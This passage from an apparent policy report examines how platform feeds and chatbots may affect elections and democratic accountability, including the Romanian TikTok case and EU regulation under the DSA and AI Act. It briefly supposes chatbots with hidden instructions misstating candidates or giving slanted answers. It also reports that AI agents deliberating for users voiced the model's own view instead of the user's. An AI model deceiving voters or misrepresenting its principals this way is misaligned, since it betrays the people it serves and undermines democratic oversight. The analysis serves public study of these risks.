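View counts cannot show whether platform AI decided Romania's election. Expert Forum, a think tank in Bucharest, found that Georgescu's TikTok account had drawn 92.8 million views and then gained another 52 million within a week just before the vote, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. That averages about 18 views for each of TikTok's 8.1 million users in Romania, but some people may have seen dozens of his videos and others none. The main hashtag's peak of about 100 million views, reported by BROD, came around 27 November, three days after the first round, so some of those views resulted from his victory. The hashtag also covered videos by his opponents.

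The vote counts show how large an effect would have been needed. Georgescu would have missed the second round if he had finished behind both Lasconi and Ciolacu. That would have happened if about 351,000 of his voters (17 per cent) had stayed at home, or if about 233,000 (11 per cent) had switched to those two rivals in the proportions that hurt him most. If 4 million voters saw his campaign on TikTok, it would have had to win over about 6 to 9 per cent of them to put him in the second round. That is a large effect by the standard of most experiments, but not impossible for a little-known candidate. In the search-engine experiments of 2015, undecided voters who knew little about the candidates were the easiest to sway.

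Even a campaign that succeeded on this scale would not prove that the ranking was decisive. Some views came from paid influencers and some from people who liked the videos and shared them, as they would have done with a chronological feed. A system that rewards engagement shows popular videos to more people, which makes them more popular still, so it is hard to separate the effect of the ranking from the videos' own appeal afterwards. TikTok could try to estimate from its records how far the same videos would have spread under a different ranking or without the fake accounts, but it has published no such estimate.

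BROD also lists reasons for the result that have little to do with TikTok. Many voters were angry with the established parties. In October the Constitutional Court had barred another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, whose supporters probably moved to Georgescu. A week after the first round, three far-right parties won about a third of the seats in parliament, so support for the far right extended well beyond Georgescu and his videos.

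The repeat election supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The Constitutional Court upheld Georgescu's exclusion from it on 11 March 2025. *The presidential elections of 2024/2025* (Andreescu, 2025) examines this ruling alongside the annulment. Simion stood with Georgescu's support and took about 41 per cent in the first round on 4 May, more than the two men's combined 37 per cent in November. He lost the second round to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 46 per cent to 54. The far right evidently did not need Georgescu's TikTok campaign to finish first. But the annulment had angered many voters, so the May result cannot show how they would have voted in November without that campaign.

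TikTok may have influenced second place more easily than first. Lasconi finished only 2,740 votes ahead of Ciolacu, so 1,371 people switching from Lasconi to Ciolacu would have put him in the second round. Any small influence could have changed that result, including a slight, unintended bias in a feed.

### Was TikTok at fault?

Nothing published shows that TikTok wanted Georgescu to win. Romania's national defence council based its charge of "preferential treatment" on the absence of electoral labels on his videos. Missing labels breach the rules, but they don't show that anyone at the company changed the ranking for him. TikTok also told the Associated Press that it had removed more than 150 accounts impersonating Georgescu and more than 650 impersonating other candidates, which doesn't suggest favouritism.

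Neglect is more plausible. TikTok bans political advertising, including paid endorsements by influencers, yet influencers posted for weeks without disclosing that they were paid. The company says it removes such posts when the authorities send it evidence, so people have often seen them by then. One account devoted to Georgescu had 1.7 million likes on the night the polls closed and disappeared only the next day. TikTok announced most of its bans after the vote. If paid comments did push videos up the feed, that was a specification failure, because the system rewarded conduct that its operator forbids.

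TikTok says in its defence that it had 95 moderators who spoke Romanian and had blocked nearly 45 million fake likes in the country since September. Those numbers cover all subjects and do not measure how much fake activity got through. The European Commission is examining whether the safeguards met the company's legal duties, in proceedings it opened in December 2024.

### Turning out only one side

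An operator could influence an election by changing turnout, without changing anyone's opinion. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how Facebook tested a way to raise turnout in the American congressional elections of 2 November 2010. About 60 million adults saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feeds, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. Around 611,000 people saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

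The researchers then matched some 6 million users with public voting records. People who saw their friends' faces in the message were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than people who saw no message. The reminder without faces had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends. The second figure is less certain because it depends on a model of how behaviour spreads through a network.

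Facebook assigned people to these groups at random. In *Engineering an Election* (2014), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain imagined Mark Zuckerberg instead favouring one candidate and showing the reminder only to users whose activity suggested that they agreed with him. Zittrain called this "digital gerrymandering". No evidence has emerged that Facebook or any other operator has done it.

The method's direct effect is small. In the invented election, reminding 500,000 supporters of one party would add about 1,950 votes and move the margin by 0.04 points. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and an equally effective reminder shown to about 138,000 supporters of one candidate would produce that many. The method's secrecy is more worrying than the size of its effect. Recipients would see an ordinary civic message and couldn't know that their neighbours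 hadn't received it. Employees would know, though, and researchers could detect the pattern by comparing the screens of users from both parties.

### What the sceptics' reviews of 2024 covered

Before dozens of countries voted in 2024, many commentators predicted that AI-generated fakes would disrupt the elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases collected by the magazine WIRED. Half of the cases involved no intention to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, by hiring an actor or editing a photograph. They concluded that misinformation depends more on people's appetite for it than on the cost of producing it.

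Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reach a similar conclusion in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They argue that voters are hard to persuade because they have long-standing loyalties and see many competing messages, and that more or better fakes do not remove these obstacles.

This is good evidence against the fear of a flood of fakes, but it covers much less of platform AI as a whole. A collection of deepfakes contains no information about how feeds ranked them or how they ranked genuine posts. Simon and Altay's point about loyalty applies to ranking too, and the null results of Meta's 2020 trials support it. It applies less well to Georgescu's voters, many of whom had barely heard of him a month earlier. Few people used chatbots for election news in 2024, which is part of the reason the findings about chatbots were reassuring.

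### The 2026 midterms

Before the November 2026 elections, campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans. Democrats still won both chambers of Congress. Their winning Senate candidates included Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, whom one advert showed plotting inside a Trojan horse, and James Talarico in Texas, whom another showed defacing a Bible.

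Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told KPBS that many of the adverts were too absurd to persuade anyone. Foreign operations also struggled to find an audience. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the analysis firm Graphika says three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

The Republicans might have done worse without the adverts, so their loss does not prove that the adverts had no effect. The result matched many of the polls, but this is also weak evidence, because polls taken late in a campaign already include any effect the adverts had had by then. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that it was too early to say whether the platforms' safeguards had worked, and that researchers depended on the companies for the data.

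X's owner, Elon Musk, gave Republicans nearly half a billion dollars and on election day posted "Vote red today!", which drew almost 12 million views before it disappeared from his account, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk deleted ‘Vote Red today’ post after Republicans’ 2026 midterm losses* (2026). The Republicans' defeat shows that his money and reach could not overcome voters' anger about prices and the war with Iran. It does not show whether X's ranking moved votes in the closest races, which none of these assessments tried to measure.

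The same gap exists for chatbots. At a meeting of researchers held days before the vote, Jonathan Nagler of New York University said that between 5 and 18 per cent of the queries in his collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations were political, and that most of those were requests for facts (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*).

Suppose that 8 per cent of voters consulted chatbots, in line with Pew's survey, that about a third of them asked for help in choosing, and that slanted answers moved a net 2 per cent of those who asked towards one party. The margin would shift by about 0.1 points. That would not have affected the national result in 2026, but it can matter in a single district. In 2024 the Democrat Adam Gray won a House seat in California by 187 votes out of about 211,000, and a 0.1-point shift in the margin there is about 210 votes. The estimate assumes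 that every chatbot leaned the same way. If Grok favoured one party and ChatGPT the other, part of the effect would cancel out, depending on how many of the district's voters used each.

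## How could these failures weaken democratic institutions between elections?

A feed or chatbot could weaken the institutions that hold elected leaders to account even if it never changes who wins an election. Political scientists often describe representative democracy as a chain of delegation. In a parliamentary system, voters choose representatives, representatives choose a government, and ministers direct the civil servants who run schools, police forces and tax offices. Each principal in the chain hands a task to an agent who usually knows more about it, so the principal-agent problems that economists studied in companies also arise in government.

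*Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) analyses two of these failures in politics. *Adverse selection* is a problem of hidden information, in which voters choose an unsuitable person. *Moral hazard* is a problem of hidden action, in which the person they chose stops serving them once in office. Strøm argues that parliamentary systems may be well suited to preventing adverse selection but are less certain to remedy moral hazard. He also warned, four years before Facebook existed, that advanced societies were losing some of their ways to screen politicians and hold them to account.

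A small example shows why observation matters so much. Suppose that a minister could award a contract to a friend, that doing so is worth 10 to her, and that losing office would cost her 100. She will refrain if the chance of losing office over it is above 10 per cent. That chance is

*p* = *r* × *h* × *v*,

where *r* is the chance that a journalist uncovers the deal, *h* is the chance that enough voters then hear about it, and *v* is the chance that they vote her out. If *r* is 0.5, *h* is 0.6 and *v* is 0.5, then *p* is 15 per cent and she behaves. If *r* and *h* each fall by a quarter, *p* drops to about 8 per cent and the deal is worth the risk.

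Platform AI could lower *r* by taking income from news organisations, *h* by showing people less news, and *v* by making voters so hostile to the other party that they forgive their own. Operators could also use money and expertise to influence the officials who are supposed to restrain them. Governments or citizens could hand public tasks to AI systems whose work they cannot check.

### Who pays for the reporting?

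In a 2026 survey of 48 markets, 54 per cent of people got news online from social media and video networks, for the first time more than from news organisations' own websites and apps (51 per cent), according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Operators therefore increasingly decide how much news people see. On X, for instance, the share of posts that came from news organisations was less than half as large in the ranked feed as in the chronological feed. Readers who stay on a platform also see none of the adverts on the publisher's own site and are less likely to subscribe.

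AI summaries can draw readers away from websites. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured this in a randomised trial with just over 1,000 Americans, who used a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, and moved the other results up. The control group saw Google as usual. Few participants worked out what the researchers had changed.

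When a search triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for those whose summary the extension had hidden, so the summaries cut these clicks by 38 per cent. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no summary, so they are unlikely to have differed in some other way. Summaries appeared on about 42 per cent of searches and so removed roughly 10 visits to outside websites for every 100 searches. A third group, whom the extension redirected to Google's conversational AI Mode, clicked even less, but this result is only suggestive because so many of them dropped out or evaded the redirection.

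Users were no more satisfied with the summaries than without them, and they clicked on adverts just as often. The loss fell on the websites that had supplied the information, rather than on the operator or its users, so it was close to a pure externality.

But the trial covered all kinds of websites, and news may be different. Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) reports that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, but that nobody knows how much of the fall was due to AI Overviews. Google had largely exempted hard news from them, so publishers of horoscopes, television guides and weather forecasts probably lost more than publishers of political news. The report also gives a much lower estimate of how common the summaries are, at about 10 per cent of American search results.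 At that rate, the trial's effect would be 2 or 3 lost visits per 100 searches instead of 10.

Other estimates of lost traffic also vary. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a study in which the summaries reduced visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 per cent. It also cites an industry survey in which the median publisher's traffic from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 was down 10 per cent on the year before.

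Chatbots are a smaller threat so far. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026) found that 10 per cent of people across its markets used them for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and that only 1 per cent called them their main source. In Britain the share was 4 per cent and in the United States 6 per cent, according to Press Gazette (2026). More than four in ten of those who used chatbots for news said they often or always clicked through to the original source, though people may overstate how often they do this. The figure for all respondents was only 4 per cent, compared with 19 per cent from search engines, but this is less bad for publishers than it looks because just 9 per cent of those respondents used chatbots for news at all.

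### From lost income to weaker oversight

Lost visits matter to democracy only if they lead to less reporting on people in power. The best evidence for that step comes from an older technology, the classified advert website Craigslist. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) studied its spread across American counties between 1995 and 2009. Classifieds supplied about 30 per cent of newspapers' revenue around 2000, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*.

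Because Craigslist reached some counties years before others, Djourelova and colleagues could compare newspapers that already faced it with those that did not. They also compared papers by how heavily they depended on classifieds, which helped to separate the effect of Craigslist from that of the internet in general. The papers that depended heavily on classifieds cut newsroom staff. These cuts fell disproportionately on politics editors and largely spared sports and entertainment writers. Political coverage shrank, readership fell, and people did not make up for it by getting more news elsewhere. The researchers also found more partisan voting and more support for ideologically extreme candidates in places with less exposure to political news.

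Craigslist weakened oversight of politicians without ranking anything by predicted engagement, and its users presumably liked the cheap adverts. An online service can therefore weaken oversight in this way while serving its operator and users well. The comparison with AI summaries is limited, because Craigslist took a separate source of income that had paid for political reporting, whereas summaries take readers, so far mostly of subjects other than politics.

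Newspapers may also respond differently this time. The Reuters Institute surveyed 280 media leaders, who expected traffic from search engines to fall by more than 40 per cent within three years. Far more planned to increase original investigations than to reduce them, while they expected to cut back on general news that chatbots can easily reproduce. If publishers can pay for these plans, reporters might uncover as much wrongdoing as before. But a fifth of the leaders surveyed, mostly from local publishers, public broadcasters and smaller countries, expected no income from licensing their work to AI companies. The risk is therefore greatest where only one reporter covers the council and nobody would replace her.

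Better answers from chatbots would not solve this problem. In the British trial, chatbots informed people as well as search engines did, so AI could raise *h*, the chance that voters hear about something a journalist has found. But a chatbot that summarises published work cannot report on a council meeting that no journalist attended, so *r* could fall even in a country whose chatbot users are well informed.

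### Politicians who adapt to the feed

Politicians watch which messages succeed, so they have a reason to attack if a ranking system gives attacks more reach than proposals. Those who refuse may lose ground to rivals who attack. Parties in several European countries told Facebook's staff that this had happened after the company changed its ranking in 2018.

Platforms also let politicians avoid journalists. The Reuters Institute says many now think they can bypass the news media altogether by giving interviews to sympathetic podcasters and YouTubers or hosting their own shows. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, started a podcast in February 2025. A politician who speaks directly to voters may well inform them, but she chooses which questions to answer, so voters learn less about what she would rather hide.

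*AI and Social Media* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2025) formally models how platforms could polarise political parties. In the model, a platform chooses its recommendations and source of revenue to maximise profit, while parties choose their positions in response to voters. Recommendations that maximise engagement shield people from views they disagree with, so voters on each side become more extreme, and the parties follow them.

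If everyone votes, two parties competing for the middle voter can both stay in the centre, however extreme other voters become. This changes if people can choose not to vote. In a simple example, which is not the model in *AI and Social Media*, 100 voters hold positions of 30, 50 or 70 on a left–right scale. Each votes for the nearest party, but only if it is within 15 points, and each party wants as many votes as possible.

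| | Voters at 30 | Voters at 50 | Voters at 70 | Where the parties settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feed | 20 | 60 | 20 | Both at 50 |
| After the feed | 40 | 20 | 40 | 45 and 55 |

Before the feed, a party that moved from 50 to 45 would win the 20 voters on its wing but lose the 30 in its half of the centre. Afterwards it would win 40 and lose only 10, so it moves, and its rival does the same in the other direction. All voters, including those who never use the platform, then have to choose between parties that are further apart.

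The model in *AI and Social Media* adds a second mechanism, advertising. Competition between parties can encourage the platform to earn its money from targeted adverts instead of subscriptions, and those adverts polarize voters further. When one party dominates, neither effect arises, and subscriptions are more profitable. On this account, platforms do the most damage where elections are competitive, which is where voters have the best chance of removing a bad government.

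The model shows that this mechanism is possible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The 2020 trials that reduced like-minded sources and removed political adverts on Facebook found no detectable effect on attitudes. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) note that other research has also questioned whether "filter bubbles" increase partisanship. They think it more likely that feeds polarize by promoting divisive posts, which expose people to the worst of the other side. These findings don't refute the model, because trials on individuals leave the parties' behaviour unchanged. But there is more direct evidence for the mechanism of attack and reward than for isolation.

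### Influence over the people who make the rules

Operators also try to influence government directly, by funding campaigns, lobbying and advising on legislation. They have an advantage over users because a single operator can have far more at stake in a rule than any single user. Suppose a rule would cost one operator €100 million a year and save 50 million users €4 each, or €200 million in all. The country would gain overall, but the operator would be willing to spend up to €100 million a year to prevent the rule, and hardly any user would give up an afternoon to save €4. In Bernheim and Whinston's terms, the legislator is a common agent, someone whom several parties try to influence at once, and on this rule only the operator has a reason to offer her much.

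Drug makers and banks have the same advantage, but an operator also selects the news that voters see about the rule, and the legislators who would vote on the rule use the operator's service to reach the public. X showed in February 2023 that a company can multiply one account's reach within days. A legislator who criticised an operator and then saw her audience shrink could not tell whether the ranking or her own posts had caused it. She might soften her criticism even if the operator had done nothing to her account and never intended to.

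Donations may affect which candidates a party selects and whose calls its leaders return, but how much a company or owner spends is weak evidence of what the money achieves. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them and would have voted the same way without the donation. Operators also oppose one another, and governments exert power over operators too, as China's content rules and the American order on "woke" AI show. A convincing case would need a law whose text changed to an operator's benefit after the operator intervened, in a way legislators would not otherwise have chosen.

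Expertise may give operators more influence than money does. Legislators who want to regulate a ranking system need someone to explain it, and the people who know it best work for the company. For example, a law might require operators to report "changes to the ranking". If the company's advisers supply a definition that covers only changes its engineers make by hand, operators would not have to report daily retraining of the model, and few outsiders would notice. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy is left, and they want policymakers to rely less on the views of industry professionals. However, rules written without technical help can be unworkable. Public bodies could employ their own specialists to provide that help, but they would have to compete with the operators to hire them.

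### Handing public work to private AI

Voters delegate power to a government, which delegates again when it buys an AI system to sort benefit claims or answer citizens' questions. In *How to Detect and Measure the AI Dangers to Democracy*, Sandri and Novelli (2026) apply principal-agent theory to AI in public administration, elections and the supply of political information. They argue that democratic principals now delegate important functions to AI systems and the companies that provide them, often without being able to monitor properly how the systems work or what they produce. Treating this as delegation helps to locate gaps in accountability, and they propose measurable indicators for comparing risks across the three fields.

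The theory of delegation does not define good performance, so Sandri and Novelli take their standards from seven characteristics of trustworthy AI listed by NIST, the American government's standards institute. They make "institutional assessability" the central condition for democratic control, which broadly means that a parliament, court or agency needs to be able to assess the system that acts for it. This requires less than full transparency. A benefits office could meet the condition by checking a random sample of decisions, even if nobody there could follow the model's calculations.

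Sandri and Novelli add that nobody can determine by measurement how serious a harm is or how much risk is acceptable, and that public bodies sometimes leave those judgments to private vendors without saying so. Suppose a vendor can make a benefits system strict or lenient. For every 10,000 claims, the strict setting wrongly pays 20 people and wrongly refuses 200, while the lenient one wrongly pays 100 and wrongly refuses 50. The strict setting prevents 80 wrong payments but adds 150 wrong refusals, so it is better only if a wrong payment is nearly twice as bad as a wrong refusal. Whether it is that bad is a political question, but if the vendor's engineers choose the default setting, they answer it, and voters who disagree cannot vote them out.

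Citizens can also delegate their own participation. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it joins discussions, writes an opinion in her name and ranks the joint statements agents have proposed. A voting rule then picks the winning statement. The user can edit or withdraw anything the agent has written, and a weekly email shows her the contribution that another AI system rates most likely to misrepresent her.

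The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a scale where 1 means the most similar, opinions that agents wrote on their own scored 0.745 on average, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as uniform at 0.747, and agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suggest that the agents were expressing the model's own view of a topic instead of the user's.

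The evidence is limited, since only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people who agree to an interview may hold more varied views than those who don't. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree. But if Low and colleagues are right, a company whose model represented a million citizens would influence all of their contributions without instructing the model to do so. A user could prevent this by reading everything her agent wrote, but that would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

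AI can also change what a government can learn from public participation. In an essay summarised in Journal of Democracy's *News & Updates*, the political scientist David Altman argues that groups already undermine democratic legitimacy by using AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. A petition with 100,000 signatures used to be evidence that many people cared enough to collect them. If software does most of the collecting, the petition is weaker evidence of public concern.

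Delegation also has benefits. Citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group debates a policy, are slow and expensive, and most people will never sit on one. Summerfield and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe experiments in which AI improved discussion between citizens. In one, a language model suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and when they did, the discussions improved and participants showed more respect for their opponents' right to disagree. In another, women in groups of Afghan men and women contributed a wider range of ideas when a language model was added. People also preferred joint statements drafted by AI to those written by humans.

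In all three experiments, people stayed in the conversation and could reject what the AI proposed, so the results support using AI to assist people more than to replace them. Summerfield and colleagues also expect AI to help officials make better use of data and to tell citizens about their rights. A person who learns from a chatbot that she can appeal against a refused benefit is better able to hold the state to account. Whether a particular system helps more than it harms depends on its error rate and on how well the officials or contractors it replaces did the job.

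### How much of this is new?

According to Sandri and Novelli, researchers broadly agree that AI worsens old democratic problems instead of creating new ones. Strøm's warning and the Craigslist study support that view, since accountability was weakening and local papers were shrinking before AI wrote any summaries. This is partly reassuring, because institutions have experience with lobbyists, partisan media and private contractors. But an old problem can become much worse when one company's decision affects hundreds of millions of people at once, and institutions that were already weak are less able to withstand the damage.

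The platforms' share of the blame for democratic decline is hard to measure. Trust in news has fallen to 37 per cent, the lowest level since 2015, but over the same years politicians attacked journalists, American aid for independent media ended in many countries, and readers moved online. Economic insecurity, inequality and leaders who deliberately weaken courts also contribute to democratic decline. People who already distrust newspapers and parties may also turn to social media for that reason, so a rise in platform use alongside a fall in trust doesn't show which caused the other.

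Researchers could separate the causes better where a technology arrives at different times in different places, as Craigslist did. By March 2026 Google had introduced AI Overviews in every market that the Reuters Institute surveyed except France, so comparing French news sites with those in neighbouring countries might show how much traffic the summaries take. It would be harder to tell this way whether French politicians were under closer scrutiny, because France also differs from its neighbours in its press, laws and politics.

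## Can law make operators answer for harm to elections?

An operator has little reason to protect a citizen who never uses its service unless the law makes harming her expensive. Laws can also help users, who cannot see what a feed left out and may have no good alternative to the service. The table lists the main legal tools and the agency problem each addresses, with examples from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA).

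| Problem | Legal tool | Example in the DSA | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Disclosure, audits, data for researchers | Articles 37 and 40 | Can reveal harm without stopping it |
| Hidden action | Duties backed by fines | Articles 34 and 35 | Somebody must define and prove the harm |
| Lack of exit | A choice of ranking | Article 38 | Few users switch, and non-users have no say |

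American law offers much less of this, because the constitution protects many ranking decisions as speech.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population (Peers, 2026). At least once a year, the operator of such a service must assess the "systemic risks" that the service's design and use create, including harm to elections and civic debate (Article 34). Article 35 requires the operator to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as changing how the service ranks posts.

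An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Only the Commission can enforce the duties on systemic risk, according to *The Commission takes the lead* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

These duties concern effects, not motives, so they can cover a conflict of interest, a specification failure or an externality. The Commission does not have to prove that an operator wanted angrier campaigns, only that it ignored or mishandled the risk. But the operator writes the first assessment and may leave out important parts of its service. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its service. She argues that the reports should have covered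 Grok, either as part of X or as a "related system". Her study concerns sexual images of children, but an operator could omit a chatbot's answers about elections in the same way.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes outsiders less dependent on the operator's account. Researchers may collect publicly visible data from the service, and researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. Internal data could show how many voters saw a campaign's material and, if the operator has run experiments, perhaps how it affected their votes. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers from news sites.

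Article 38 requires operators to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not profile the user. Operators can rank posts in this version by general popularity rather than by date, which still rewards posts that provoke reactions. A Commission official put the share of TikTok users who use its version at only 0.2 per cent, according to an Armenian news report, mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026) ("The EU accuses TikTok of developing an algorithm that creates 'rabbit holes'"). That would be about 270,000 of TikTok's 136 million users in the EU.

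About a quarter of the Americans in the 2023 experiment on X used its chronological feed, so the design and prominence of the alternative probably matter. In October 2025 a first-instance court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed that isn't based on profiling and keep it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled feed. But even a popular alternative might change few opinions, since switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on opinions in the experiments that tried it.

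### Where the cases stand

The Commission has fined only one operator of a political feed. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, described in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). X sold blue checkmarks without verifying the buyers, although users could take the marks as proof of identity. Its archive of adverts was hard to use and partly incorrect. X also obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to repair the archive and give researchers access. The plan is now binding, according to *DSA* (2026) in the Romanian newspaper Curierul Național.

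All three breaches made manipulation harder to detect. None concerned whether X's ranking favoured Musk or his politics, so the fine is not evidence either way. The Commission is examining the ranking in a separate part of the case. In January 2026 it extended that inquiry to X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. It also opened an inquiry into the Grok chatbot, mainly over illegal content such as sexual deepfakes. The chatbot inquiry was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote in December 2026.

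The case against TikTok is the one most directly about an election. The Commission opened it on 17 December 2024, eleven days after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential vote. The Romanian news site Gândul reports in *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* that the Commission is checking whether coordinated or automated accounts exploited TikTok's recommendations, how the company handled paid political content, and whether its safeguards suited Romania's language and regions. In October 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the inquiry was continuing and that every later election in Europe was contributing to it. This may produce a stronger case, but Romanians voted in the repeat election before the Commission had reached a conclusion about the first.

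| Inquiry | Opened | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advert archive, researchers' access | December 2023 | €120 million fine, repair plan accepted |
| X: ranking | December 2023, extended January 2026 | Open |
| X: Grok | January 2026 | Open |
| TikTok: Romanian election | December 2024 | Open |
| TikTok: "rabbit holes" in the For You feed | February 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach |
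| Meta: disinformation and visibility of political content | April 2024 | Open |

Nobody has yet won or lost a case over political ranking under the EU's Digital Services Act. The closest case is the European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November 2026 that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risk that its feed keeps showing people harmful material they have engaged with. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns sadness, isolation and body image. An official quoted by mitk.am said the inquiry had focused on mental health because the evidence there was strongest.

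The remedy the Commission has in mind would also affect political videos. NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, such as a tap on "not interested", and perhaps to stop using viewing time to rank videos. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still contest them or offer changes.

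By December 2026 the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings under the DSA but fined only three companies, according to *Soziale Medien* on the German news site inSüdthüringen. Two of the three, Temu and AliExpress, are online shops. Critics call the Commission hesitant, and it replies that its decisions have to survive in court.

The pace matters because an operator keeps the gains from a breach until a decision arrives. Suppose that a breach earns an operator a share *g* of its annual turnover each year, that a case takes *T* years, and that the operator has a probability *q* of receiving the maximum fine. The breach pays if

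*gT* > 0.06*q*.

If a case takes three years and the operator has a one-in-four chance of being fined 6 per cent of its annual turnover, any breach that earns more than 0.5 per cent of turnover a year is profitable on average. An owner who wants political influence more than money may break the law even at a loss.

The Commission can act faster when it threatens urgent measures. On 22 April 2024 it told TikTok that it intended to suspend some features of TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the features itself two days later, according to the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*. That speed would be useful in the last week of a campaign, but the same power would also be useful to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

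### Are chatbots covered?

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot subject to the strictest rules. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the duties to assess and reduce risks to elections do not yet apply to it.

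The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but does not always do so. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unclear whether the chat function alone falls under the designation. They argue that it could count as a related system, in which case OpenAI would have to assess it too. If the duties applied only to search, they might not cover some of the least reliable answers voters receive, since answers without a linked source were often incomplete in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit.

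Other chatbots fall under these rules only if they are part of a large service or qualify on their own. Google's AI summaries appear inside a search engine that the Commission has already designated, and Vergnolle makes a similar case for Grok on X. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, the companies behind other assistants that search the web are probably watching the decision closely. The risk duties would not cover a small chatbot, even if it gave every user the wrong polling date.

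### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems more by their purpose and risk than by their number of users. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that violate the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

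A chatbot with hidden instructions to misstate a candidate's record might meet these conditions, but a regulator would have to show that the deception changed decisions and that a changed vote counts as significant harm. Ordinary persuasion remains lawful, and a feed that promotes angry posts because users react to them may not use any deceptive technique.

The Act also classes as high-risk any AI system intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, keep records, allow human oversight and test its accuracy. Tools that only organise a campaign, and whose output voters never see, are exempt. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, so they will not be in force for the French presidential election of April 2027.

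Most feeds and general chatbots probably fall outside the high-risk category because it depends on the purpose the provider declares. A company that offers its chatbot for homework, recipes and news does not intend it to influence votes, even if it does. A campaign that used the same chatbot to canvass voters could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed classing the recommendation systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk, but the final law left them out.

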